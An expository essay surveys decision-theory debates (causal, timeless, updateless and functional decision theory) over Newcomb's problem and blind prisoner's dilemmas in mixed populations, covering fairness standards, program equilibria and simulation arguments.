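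CDT agents also have a reason to build cooperative programs when the programs can read each other's code. If you know that the other person has submitted a FairBot, submitting another FairBot gets you 5 and submitting DefectBot gets you 1. Your choice of program causes the other program's move, so CDT recommends the FairBot. In Dai's three-player game, the same causal reasoning recommended submitting a CDT program. Omega's programs had read the CDT program's code too, but they couldn't tell when they were playing against it.

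In a blind mixed population, agents cannot cooperate by reading each other's code. TDT agents still reason alike, so they can benefit from making the same choice as one another, but they can no longer deny that benefit to CDT agents.

### Populations of programs

In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs that included DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, and programs with higher scores became more common. When the programs could read each other's code, every population ended in full cooperation. Sometimes only DUPOC survived, but it usually shared the population with CooperateBot and a program that cooperates with any program that cooperates with CooperateBot.

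The surviving programs all score 2, so selection doesn't favour any of them over the others, and CooperateBot could become more common by chance. DefectBot scores 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two survivors, so it could invade if CooperateBots made up more than two thirds of the population.

Duclaux and colleagues then gave the programs only partial information about their opponents. Each program received a probability for each possible opponent, and cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with was high enough. The researchers measured transparency on a scale from 0, where the probabilities give no information about the opponent, to 1, where they identify it exactly.

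Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs required a total probability of 0.8 and the information came from how programs behave, no population reached full cooperation at a transparency of 0.47, and all did at 0.48. When programs required only 0.5, the threshold was 0.14. When they required certainty, only full transparency was enough. The exact figures depend on the choice of programs, but a population can evidently cooperate without full transparency.

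Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had a language model, Kimi-K2, write the programs. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The agents could read the programs their opponents had submitted in the previous round. In a ten-move prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on where it started. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over the population.

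These results are weaker evidence about the one-shot game, because a player in a repeated game can punish a defector on the next move. The programs also relied on their opponents' code mostly in the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma they later became simpler, often turning into variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

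## 2016 to 2021: whether the comparison is fair

The usual argument for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is that one-boxers get rich. In a mixed population, though, the CDT agents end up richer than the TDT agents by the amount in box A. Anyone who defends TDT on the grounds that its followers get rich has to explain why the same argument doesn't count against it here.

### The argument from riches

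Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, gave the two-boxers' standard answer, that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". By the time two-boxers choose, their box B is already empty, so they can get at most $1,000, and they take it. One-boxers find a full box and leave $1,000 behind.

Lewis wanted one-boxers and two-boxers to agree that a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded with regret that one-boxers needn't agree. Suppose the predictor instead announces that he will leave a million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by the standard of EDT. EDT favours one-boxing when x is greater than y + 0.001, where x is your probability that the million is there if you one-box and y is your probability that it is there if you two-box.

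- If x is less than y + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards it. But then x is close to 1 and y is close to 0.
- If x equals y + 0.001, neither choice is irrational, so he never leaves a million. But then x and y are both about 0.
- If x is greater than y + 0.001, two-boxing is irrational, so he rewards that. But then x is close to 0 and y is close to 1.

Each case contradicts its own assumption, because the predictor's promise to reward a choice makes that choice rational for an EDT agent. Lewis called the dispute a standoff because two-boxers can consistently hold that the one-boxers' riches prove nothing, and one-boxers can consistently hold that they prove a lot. Bales (2018) also argues in *Richness and Rationality* that riches can't settle whether CDT is correct.

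Lewis's proof compares one agent's two options, whereas the taunt about riches compares two agents. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers come out ahead in both comparisons. In a population that is half TDT and half CDT, a TDT agent expects $500,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, but it knows that its CDT neighbours average $501,000. If they ask why it isn't as rich as they are, it has to give the reply Lewis gave for two-boxers, that the larger sum was never one of its options.

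*Why one-box?*, a LessWrong discussion, describes the same move as a distinction between winning agents and winning decisions. The two-boxer in it accepts that one-boxing agents win, but judges a decision only by what it causes. A one-boxer who argued with the author dismissed this as hair-splitting. A TDT agent in a mixed population needs a similar distinction, because it must say that one-boxing is the best output for its algorithm even though agents with a different algorithm win more.

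Schwarz (2012), in *Poor one-boxers*, describes a case where two-boxers can taunt one-boxers for being poorer, without a mixed population. You care only about the money you can spend today. Each morning you receive a pension payment of $1,000 if you two-boxed yesterday and $100 if you one-boxed. You then face a small Newcomb's problem, with $10 in box A, $100 or nothing in box B, and a predictor who is 99% accurate. Today's choice can't affect today's pension, so an EDT agent one-boxes and a CDT agent two-boxes. On average, the EDT agent has $199 a day and the CDT agent has $1,011. Schwarz, a two-boxer, thinks it would be unfair to ridicule one-boxers for this, and that one-boxers' ridicule of two-boxers is unfair for the same reason.

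An FDT agent wouldn't be poor here. The same algorithm also made yesterday's choice, so two-boxing every day yields $1,011 and one-boxing every day yields $199, and the agent two-boxes. Schwarz also describes a version with a long line of copies, in which each copy's choice sets the next one's pension, and linked copies should two-box there too. Linked agents can gain by two-boxing when it makes their copies richer, but in the mixed population two-boxing makes their copies poorer.

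### Ninety-nine agents and one

Yudkowsky (2016) considered a larger version of Dai's game in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament*, posted on 21 July to Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. One argument for logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT, was that it handles a strictly wider class of problems than CDT, so nobody loses by switching. Dai's counterexample was a tournament in which 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against one another without seeing each other's code.

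With Dai's payoffs, the CDT agent gets 99 × 6 = 594 and each LDT agent gets 98 × 5 = 490. These scores come from different sets of opponents, so Yudkowsky also considered a newcomer that joins 98 LDT agents:

| Newcomer | If it cooperates | If it defects |
|---|---|---|
| LDT agent | 490 | 98 |
| CDT agent | 490 | 588 |

The LDT newcomer cooperates for 490 and the CDT newcomer defects for 588.

Yudkowsky offered two replies. One was to add LDT-Prime, the variant that isn't linked to the others, to the comparison. It also gets 588, and it does better than CDT on other problems with predictors, so the extra 98 points don't come from anything specific to CDT.

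That is correct, but it doesn't improve the case for LDT, because LDT-Prime also beats LDT by 98 points. Someone who could enter only one agent should still choose something other than LDT. The advantage disappears if too many people do this, because LDT-Primes linked to one another face the same limit as any small group of defectors, about a fifth of the players.

His other reply was that the tournament is unfair to LDT, because the LDT newcomer faces 98 opponents who will mirror its choice and its rival doesn't. He compared this to a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, Omega worked out whether the LDT algorithm would take the money, and bombed an orphanage if it would. An LDT agent leaves the bill, but a CDT agent picks it up and chides the LDT agent for refusing money that was available to anyone passing by, since Omega has already gone. The CDT agent thinks they both faced the same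 choice, while the LDT agent thinks Omega attached a terrible consequence to its algorithm's output and none to its rival's.

The comparison is apt because in both cases an LDT agent's choice comes with bad results that a CDT agent's identical choice doesn't. But Omega's rule about the orphanage singles out LDT, while the tournament has no rule about any theory. If you replace the 98 LDT agents with 98 CDT agents, both newcomers defect and get the same 98. The LDT agent trails the CDT agent only when most of the other players use LDT, and it then gets 490 instead of 98.

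A commenter, Jaime Sevilla Molina, didn't see how LDT was losing. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an LDT agent gets 198 points by cooperating with 99 others and about half as many by defecting. If the aim were to outscore the CDT agent, the game would be rigged, but a CDT agent in the same position couldn't win it either.

A commenter below the article then objected that Yudkowsky was putting the two agents in different universes. The commenter argued that a fair test would describe one universe with a blank in it, such as "{blank} against a CDT agent and 100 LDT agents", and try each agent in the blank. Yudkowsky agreed and rewrote the example. The new test is cleaner, but the CDT agent still wins. With Dai's payoffs, it gets 601 in that blank, while an LDT agent gets 500.

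You could instead give each newcomer 98 opponents of its own kind. The LDT agent then gets 490 and the CDT agent gets 98. That comparison also treats the theories alike, but it addresses the separate question of which theory a whole population should use.

In the end, Yudkowsky conceded that the orphanage example was technically enough to refute the claim that LDT agents end up rich on a strictly larger class of fair problems, because CDT agents would count that example as fair. He also granted that the tournament seems like a natural or realistic way for a CDT agent to get more than an LDT agent.

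### What makes a problem fair

A year later, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, called a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem qualifies, because the predictor "doesn't care how or why you one-box". They acknowledged that no theory can win in every problem, since a mind reader could reward people for following EDT. But they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory.

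Omega also ignores why anyone one-boxes in the mixed population. Whether the problem meets the definition of fairness depends on what you hold fixed. If the other agents' choices stay as they are, every two-boxer expects qB + A and every one-boxer expects qB, whatever theory they follow. If linked agents change together, as FDT assumes, a TDT agent that two-boxes gets A while a CDT agent that two-boxes expects qB + A. The payoff then depends on which algorithm made the choice, so the problem is unfair. It also fails Yudkowsky's 2010 condition that nothing about you should matter except what you choose or would choose, because being linked to half the population greatly affects your payoff.

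Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, proposed a standard that reverses the verdicts. His first example replaces Omega with an observer who puts $1,000,000 in box B for people with blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to one-box and others tend to two-box. The one-boxers get rich, but only because of their eyes, and each of them would have had $1,000 more by two-boxing. Wells concludes that wealth is evidence of rationality only if the agents being compared had equal opportunities. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet this condition, because one-boxers usually find a full box and two-boxers usually find an empty one. In the mixed population, everyone's box is full with probability q, so the opportunities are equal, and by Wells's standard the CDT agents' extra money counts in their favour.

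Under Benja Fallenstein's 2014 definition, a problem is fair if the same action always brings the same outcome. Both problems meet this definition as long as the population is fixed and you compare expected payoffs.

| Standard | Newcomb's problem | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2010): only your choices matter | Fair | Unfair |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, with linked agents changing together | Fair | Unfair |
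| Wells: equal opportunities | Unfair | Fair |
| Fallenstein: same action, same outcome | Fair | Fair |

Each standard of fairness that favours one decision theory excludes the problem on which that theory loses. Under Fallenstein's standard, each theory wins one of the two problems. With the usual payoffs, TDT agents get $999,000 more than causal agents in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 less in the mixed population.

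Yudkowsky and Soares knew of a difficulty with their definition. Suppose a game uses a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The real Fiona always loses, while a CDT agent called Carl might win. They thought it would be fairer to compare Fiona's result in this game with Carl's result in a game that punishes people for acting like Carl, but they didn't know how to translate problems this way in general. The mixed population is hard to translate too. If Omega draws from a population of CDT agents instead, box B is always empty and everyone gets $1,000, so the translation produces a tie rather than a defeat for CDT.

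Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, asked when two agents face the same problem. Their situations are physically equivalent if the same acts have the same consequences, experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things, and epistemically equivalent if they assign the same probability to every proposition. In the mixed population, a TDT agent and a CDT agent are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if they know their own theories, the TDT agent expects an empty box if it two-boxes, and the CDT agent doesn't. Requiring epistemic equivalence would rule out the comparison, but as Skalse notes, it would also rule out Newcomb's problem for agents who know their own theories, because each could predict its own choice and infer what was in the box.

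Skalse's own example is a problem built against a particular theory, whose followers can get at most $1,000 while others get $2,000. If the followers are right to settle for $1,000 because their theory would get them nothing if it recommended the other box, then others are right to take the $2,000, and what is rational depends on which theory you already follow. Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two groups face different problems. A defender of TDT must similarly say that one-boxing is right for TDT agents and two-boxing is right for LDT-Prime, even though both face the same boxes.

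### Schwarz and MacAskill on functional decision theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The journal rejected it, and Schwarz published his objections in 2018. Levinstein and Soares argued for FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denied that FDT agents clearly do better than CDT agents, since that depends on the environment, what the agents care about and how you measure success. A blackmail problem from Yudkowsky and Soares illustrates the effect of the measure. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to withhold information whose release would cost you $1,000,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that you will pay, but she wrongly predicts this for 0.09% of people who would refuse. People who would pay always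 lose $1,000, while people who would refuse lose $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. But among people who have already received the threat, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000.

Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count the problems an agent avoids because of its own dispositions, as an engineer would when designing an agent. But an FDT agent goes further and considers what would happen if FDT gave all its followers a different recommendation. His example is a person deciding whether to have children, who knows that having them would make life miserable. The person's father probably followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the person would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them despite the misery. One commenter thought the example was inconsistent, because the father must have had an FDT father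 too, and so on back. Schwarz replied that he meant the links between generations to be only probable.

For the mixed population, this is the difference between building one agent and writing the algorithm for all of them. Schwarz asks why an FDT agent doesn't just suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice. An agent that reasoned this way would one-box in Newcomb's problem, because Omega examines that agent. In a large mixed population it would two-box, because Omega almost certainly simulated another agent, and it would average about $501,000 if half the population one-boxed. But if all the TDT agents reasoned this way, they would all two-box and get $1,000 each.

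Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about other people. Such an agent cooperates with its twin because it values the twin's payoff as well as its own. This works less well among strangers. With Dai's payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 5, so an agent that cares equally about both always cooperates. In a blind population with a share q of caring agents and the rest selfish CDT agents, a caring agent gets 5q and a selfish one gets 1 + 5q. TDT agents also get 1 point less than CDT agents when they cooperate, but they stop cooperating when their share falls below 0.2. At q = 0.1, caring agents get 0.5 points each, while TDT agents would get 1.

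MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, attacked FDT with an example called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will certainly kill you, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to go right, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends the left box unless dying this way is worse than losing $10²⁶, because a policy of going right always costs $100 and a policy of going left almost always costs nothing. MacAskill thinks that anyone certain of the outcome of each act should take the better outcome, and that FDT does badly by any precise version of its own standard of getting the most utility.

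A TDT agent in the mixed population doesn't violate that principle, because it doesn't know whether box B is full. MacAskill's objections about algorithms are more relevant to this case. In one, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She isn't running your algorithm, so FDT would naturally treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. If Omega drew from a population of ordinary people whose choices were only correlated with yours in this way, an FDT agent would take both boxes and get as much as a CDT agent. MacAskill credits Abram Demski with suggesting that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing in such cases, but thinks this would remove much of the motivation for the theory.

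MacAskill also argues that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign when, and only when, ours doesn't. Whether the two calculators compute the same thing depends on what the sign means in that country. If he is right, there may be no exact figure for q, the share of agents linked to you. In Newcomb's mixed population this seldom affects what a TDT agent should do, because one-boxing is better whether q is 0.02 or 0.5. In Dai's blind prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold is 0.2, cooperating could be better under one interpretation and defecting under another.

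### Agents who pay voluntarily

If an agent ends up poorer than its rivals, its defenders can always say it had worse opportunities. That defense is less convincing if the agent pays money it could have kept, and philosophers have looked for such cases on both sides.

Wells's example targets EDT. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which seems pointless. A reliable predictor guesses which you will do and then sets a light. She turns it on if the box contains the cheque and she expects you to take it for free, and off if the box contains the invoice and she expects you to pay. Otherwise she tosses a coin. If she is never wrong, an EDT agent that has seen the light expects:

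| Light | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

For example, if the light is on and the agent pays, the predictor must have expected it to pay, and she would have turned the light off if the box had contained the invoice. So paying is evidence of a cheque. The EDT agent would pay whether the light was on or off, for an average loss of $2,000. Knowing this, it pays a $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free either way, and gains $1,000 on average.

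FDT agents avoid this problem if they choose a whole policy in advance. The coin determines what is in the box regardless of their policy, so paying for the box only loses them $3,000. They take the box for free and do as well as CDT agents.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case against CDT in which a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. The box you buy therefore contains money only a quarter of the time, so you lose $0.25 on average. But a CDT agent treats the contents as fixed, and it knows that the seller expected it to buy at most one box. By its own estimate, at least one box must then have a 50% or higher chance of containing $3, which makes that box worth at least $0.50 more than its price,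 so the agent buys one.

If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for $0.20, a CDT agent accepts because it foresees that it will otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. It could have turned down both offers and kept all its money, so Lewis's reply that two-boxers never had a better option doesn't apply. A TDT agent buys nothing if the seller's predictions depend on the agent's algorithm.

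Unlike Omega, the seller profits from the game, and she needs to be only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can still profit by offering between $2 and $2.22 instead of $3. A CDT agent could protect itself by tossing a coin, but she could empty the boxes whenever she sees it do so. Oesterheld and Conitzer thought it more promising to let the agent consider several probability estimates and judge each option by the worst of them. The agent would then decline to buy a box but would still two-box in both Newcomb's problem and the mixed population, so this version of CDT would keep its lead over TDT in that population.

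TDT agents in the mixed population don't lose money in this way. They average qB or A, whichever is larger, so they never average less than the $1,000 they would get if they all two-boxed. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that it is unrealistic to demand that a theory always get the highest payoff, because somebody could reward people for using a rival theory. They think losing money you could have kept is a much more serious fault. By that standard, the mixed population isn't a serious problem for TDT.

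In 2026, Neal examined another such case, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed calls Newcomb insurance. Box A is empty, and box B contains $100 if the predictor expected you to one-box. After choosing, you must bet on the prediction. You win $25 or lose $75 if you bet that it was right, and win $75 or lose $25 if you bet that it was wrong. If the predictor is 80% accurate, both CDT and EDT recommend betting that it was right. Here are two of the possible plans:

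| Plan | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Average for those who follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 | $85 |
| Two-box, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 | $15 |

Everyone who follows the first plan would have made $50 more with the second, yet they are on average $70 richer than those who follow the second. Ahmed uses the case to argue that "you could have done better" is no more of an objection to EDT than to CDT. Neal doubts that anyone could set up this problem without simulating people's thoughts. A CDT agent choosing between plans keeps changing its mind, because leaning towards either box makes the other look better. Its final choice may be too erratic to predict.

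A CDT agent choosing between the seller's two boxes is unstable in the same way, since whichever box it buys, it wishes it had bought the other. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who has a deterministic program's source code can predict its choice perfectly, however the program makes that choice.

### The dispute in 2026

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived many of these objections in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), which argues that FDT gives hardly any advice until somebody explains how one algorithm's output would change if another's did. Statistical correlation can't be the explanation, because FDT is supposed to ignore mere correlations. This problem affects the mixed population whenever the TDT agents are similar but not identical.

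The post also proposes that if two methods of prediction always give the same answers, your choice shouldn't depend on which one the predictor used. Suppose a gene matches people's choices 99.9% of the time, and a simulation gives the same predictions as the gene. FDT recommends two-boxing if the predictor looked at the gene and one-boxing if she ran the simulation.

The two methods would give different answers for FDT agents. If these agents two-box whenever the predictor looks at the gene, they do so whether or not they have it, so the predictor wrongly expects those without the gene to one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar point about an old example in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. The correlation has to come from a population that uses some other decision procedure,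 and the agent has to be unaware of this.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that FDT wouldn't help its followers if a government tortured them for believing in it. A commenter on LessWrong replied that somebody could punish the followers of any theory, which is why people call such problems unfair, and that FDT wins on the fair ones. This answers the government example well, but it doesn't answer the mixed population, where Omega's rules don't mention any theory and a CDT agent still gets more.

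*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the debate as an impasse and suggests interpreting these theories in terms of commitment. In a large mixed population, committing to one-box would benefit CDT agents only if enough of them did so together, because an agent that committed alone would lose almost $1,000.

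## 2018 to 2026: when the other agents have different goals

A CDT agent in that position would gladly pay the $1,000 if it valued strangers' money as much as its own. In February 2018 cousin_it, who had earlier proposed the example of the child born with CDT, suggested that decision theory can solve games when the players share goals, but not otherwise.

### Players who want the same thing

cousin_it's *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* is about games in which all the players have the same utility function, meaning that they value every outcome alike. In these games, everyone using UDT is a Nash equilibrium, and it gives everyone the highest possible expected utility.

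Let U(s) be the expected utility, shared by all players, of a combination of strategies s, one for each player. Let s* be the combination with the highest U. If one player deviates from s*, the result is another combination, whose U can't be higher, so the player can't gain by deviating.

On this argument, you can follow UDT without knowing that the others run your algorithm. The usual version of UDT refers to itself, as TDT's decision formula does. For years, cousin_it had said that nobody could use that version in real life, because it requires proving detailed theorems about other people's minds. The 2018 version only requires the others to be rational enough and to have no incentive to cheat.

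The prisoner's dilemma is outside this class because the players value the same outcome differently. With Dai's payoffs, if you defect and the other player cooperates, the outcome is worth 6 to you and 0 to them. No combination of moves is best for both of you. If you both cared about the total, like Schwarz's caring agents, mutual cooperation would be best for both of you, worth 10 to each.

cousin_it also suggested a wider class, in which players can have different utility functions as long as some of them can jointly secure the best result possible for each of them. This still leaves out the prisoner's dilemma, where your best possible result is 6 and you can get it only at the other player's expense. cousin_it found it a bit worrying to exclude even the perfectly symmetrical case, but thought it might belong to a theory of bargaining. Reducing game theory to decision theory, in cousin_it's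 view, would be like going back from Einstein to Newton. cousin_it had also predicted that the work on programs that cooperate by proof would produce "a zoo of solutions" instead of a single best one, and thought that this was how it had turned out.

A commenter objected that players with the same goal can still end up in a poor equilibrium. One of cousin_it's own examples can illustrate this. Two people in separate rooms each press button 1 or button 2. They win $100 each if both press 1, $200 each if both press 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both pressing 1 is an equilibrium too, because a player who switches alone wins nothing instead of $100.

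Another commenter concluded that UDT isn't necessarily your best option if the others aren't using it. For example, if the other person is going to press 1, you should too. The commenter thought it more accurate to say that you are justified in assuming the others use UDT than to say that you don't need the assumption. cousin_it agreed and was very unsure about the whole idea. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* raises the same difficulty for UDT in general, namely how two UDT agents are supposed to predict each other, or trust each other once they have.

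### A causal agent that may be the simulation

Newcomb's problem belongs to the shared-goal class if Omega predicts by simulation and the simulated agent wants the real one to have the money. An agent that knew it was real could still gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. But if neither agent can tell whether it is the real one, they have to use the same policy, and the best policy is to one-box.

Neal's argument about being the simulation leads a CDT agent to the same conclusion without any theory of linked choices, and it doesn't need even odds. Let p now be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that it is the simulation. It one-boxes when:

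pB > (1 − p)A, or p > A/(A + B)

With the usual sums, the threshold is just under one in a thousand.

| Credence p of being the simulation | Advantage of one-boxing for a CDT agent |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −$499.50 |
| 0.001 | $1 |
| 0.01 | $9,010 |
| 1/2 | $499,500 |
| 2/3 | $666,333 |

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a rational agent in Newcomb's problem should have significant credence that it is the predictor's simulation. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* makes a similar argument for the version where you can see what is in both boxes. Even a small credence would be enough to favor one-boxing, because one-boxing could multiply the final payoff by a thousand. The credence should also be large. In one of the post's cases, two standard rules for reasoning about which copy you are both give a credence of 2/3.

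This kind of one-boxing depends on how Omega predicts. If Omega uses a gene or a psychological profile, it runs no simulation that the agent could be, so p is 0 and the CDT agent two-boxes.

As Neal noted, a CDT agent's choice also depends on what the simulated agent wants. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Omega can therefore make a CDT agent two-box again by simulating an agent with the same decision algorithm but a different goal. Suppose the real agent would spend the money on paperclips and the simulated one would spend it on staples. A CDT agent in the simulation has no reason to buy paperclips for an agent whose goal it doesn't share, so it two-boxes. A TDT agent still one-boxes, because the same algorithm makes both choices.

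Even when CDT agents share a goal, they can all end up two-boxing. Neal's predictor, for example, runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. An agent that can't tell whether it is real might assign a probability of 3/4 to being a simulation. If it expects the other instances to two-box, its own choice can't change the majority. One-boxing then achieves nothing if the agent is a simulation and costs $1,000 if it is real. So every instance two-boxes, and the real one gets $1,000. A UDT agent compares whole policies and one-boxes nearly every time, because that policy is worth about $1,000,000.

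*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves a general result of this kind for agents that act several times without remembering having done so, in a world that doesn't contain their code. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is a rule for estimating which instance you are that gives more weight to possibilities containing more instances of you. A CDT agent that uses SIA ends up with a locally optimal policy, which roughly means that no small change would improve it. Every UDT policy is locally optimal and also the best overall.

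### Separate purses in a mixed population

In a large mixed population, where the simulated agent is usually a stranger, an agent that wants money only for itself does best if everyone else one-boxes while it takes both boxes. The agents can't all get this outcome, so the situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma.

The resemblance depends on the size of the population, though. In a population of N agents, you get B if everyone one-boxes. If you alone two-box, you get:

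(1 − 1/N) × B + A

A lone two-boxer gets more than B only when N is above 1,000, the same number at which converting to TDT stops being worthwhile for a lone CDT agent. In a population of 100, universal one-boxing gets you $1,000,000 and two-boxing alone gets you $991,000. When N is below 1,000, universal one-boxing is everyone's favourite outcome, so the game falls into cousin_it's wider class even though the agents are selfish. Dai's prisoner's dilemma never falls into that class for single agents, because nobody plays against itself and a lone defector always gets 6 instead of 5.

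If the players are linked groups instead of single agents, a group's share of the population replaces 1/N. In Newcomb's problem, a group that makes up more than a thousandth of the population prefers universal one-boxing to being the only group that two-boxes. In the blind prisoner's dilemma, a group that makes up more than a fifth prefers universal cooperation to being the only group that defects. Two groups that each make up half the population therefore have no conflict, since each would get 5 if everyone cooperated and 3.5 if it alone defected. The conflict comes from agents or groups small enough to profit from everyone else's cooperation without reducing it much.

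### Why a CDT agent might not convert

A main argument for TDT and its relatives was that agents who reflect on their own decision theory should want to adopt them. CDT agents who expect to face Newcomb's problem do want to change their decision theory, but in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai used his blind game to question whether the argument holds in general.

Dai says in the post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group behind FDT, perhaps made a mistake in presenting it as a clear advance. He suggests that more philosophers might have become interested if the institute had said that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. He lists seven problems he considers unsolved, including the blind game, and says he isn't sure UDT is even on the right track.

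Another problem on the list concerns what he calls indexical values, which refer to the agent itself, such as wanting money in your own purse. If you are about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against your copy, you want both players to cooperate. After the copying, each of you would like to get 6 by defecting while the other cooperates, so your values now recommend something you earlier wanted to prevent. UDT avoids this difficulty because its utility function cannot express indexical values, but Dai objects that humans seem to have them.

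In the comments, Dai argued that the blind game was important because a CDT agent among many UDT agents wouldn't want to become more like them, which removes a major argument for UDT. Omega could produce the same result by punishing agents for using UDT, but Dai considered that contrived and his own example more natural.

One commenter thought Dai's game was contrived too, because the UDT agents' cooperation would collapse at once if they could secretly change their code. Dai disagreed, because a UDT agent that considers becoming a CDT agent expects the linked agents to do the same, and so expects to lose by switching. Both kinds of agent can therefore reflect indefinitely without converging on the same decision theory.

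Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, suggested a way for the CDT agent to convert without losing anything. The agents in her theory first try to get their best possible payoff, then gradually lower their demands until some coalition can guarantee its members what they demand. How quickly an agent lowers its demands may depend on its prior (the beliefs it starts with). In Dai's three-player game, three agents with the same prior would all cooperate. With different priors, two might cooperate while a more stubborn one defected, so a CDT agent could convert to a stubborn variant and do no worse.

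Kosoy corrected some of her claims during the exchange and described the idea as half-baked. Dai found her account of the game plausible but asked how an agent should choose its prior, and said an arbitrary choice would leave him unsatisfied. Kosoy answered that no prior is best in every universe. If she is right, the CDT agent can adopt the new theory but still has no reason to become like the agents it exploits.

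### Being a CDT agent or just being different

Another commenter thought that the CDT agent wins because it can choose differently from everyone else, not because it follows CDT. If several UDT agents had the same source code and another had slightly different code, that one might defect too. LDT-Prime had the same advantage in Yudkowsky's tournament.

Dai replied that the general hope was for UDT agents to stay linked despite slight or even large differences in their code. Otherwise the claim that they cooperate with each other would be false or of little practical use, since there is no reason to expect them all to have identical code. The commenter wasn't sure this hope was justified, and expected that a small difference in code or circumstances could break cooperation based on symmetry.

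*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that the answer depends on how FDT is formulated. Real agents only approximate a decision theory, so two of them will run similar but not identical algorithms. In one version of FDT, an agent considers what would follow if its own algorithm gave a different output, much as a causal agent considers what would follow from a different act. According to the post, this agent doesn't reliably cooperate with one that is merely similar. In the other version, an agent estimates how likely the other algorithm is to cooperate, given that its own does. With Dai's payoffs, this agent should cooperate with one that matches its move more than 60% of the time. The post recommends the second version because it can tolerate many small differences between agents.

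If this is right, the first version would also have trouble in a mixed population. Its followers might each treat their algorithm as a group of one. They would then all defect and get 1, or two-box and get $1,000.

Another commenter imagined a population of only UDT agents, with 99% in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. The agents in red rooms might reason that they are a small minority who can all defect while the majority still prefers to cooperate. With Dai's payoffs, they would get 5.95 each and the agents in blue rooms would get 4.95. The CDT agents in Dai's population would then be no better off than UDT agents with a "CDT sticker".

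The commenter noticed a problem with this. It works only if the agents' prior already includes the colour of their room. If they learn it later, they should choose a policy as if they didn't yet know it. The average payoff under a policy of defecting in red rooms is:

0.01 × 5.95 + 0.99 × 4.95 = 4.96

This is less than the 5 they would get by all cooperating, so UDT agents who learn their room colour later will cooperate in both rooms. A CDT agent defects whenever it learns that it is a CDT agent.

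The sticker also can't reproduce what happens when CDT agents are the majority. A reply pointed out that UDT agents with CDT stickers would start cooperating if they became the majority, whereas real CDT agents would keep defecting and give a UDT minority no advantage. That makes CDT more evolutionarily stable.

### Do TDT agents care about each other?

A commenter in the discussion also offered an explanation based on goals. Suppose two groups enter a prisoner's dilemma tournament, and each picks the strategy that maximises its own members' average score. If one group is much smaller, it will defect, the larger one will cooperate, and the smaller one will score higher. The commenter argued that members of the larger group do worse because they care about more agents, not because of their decision theory. They wouldn't want to become selfish, because that would harm the group they care about.

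Dai objected that decision theory must matter, since a single TDT agent gets no advantage over two CDT agents. The commenter replied that the comparison becomes symmetrical if each group can coordinate internally and cares only about itself.

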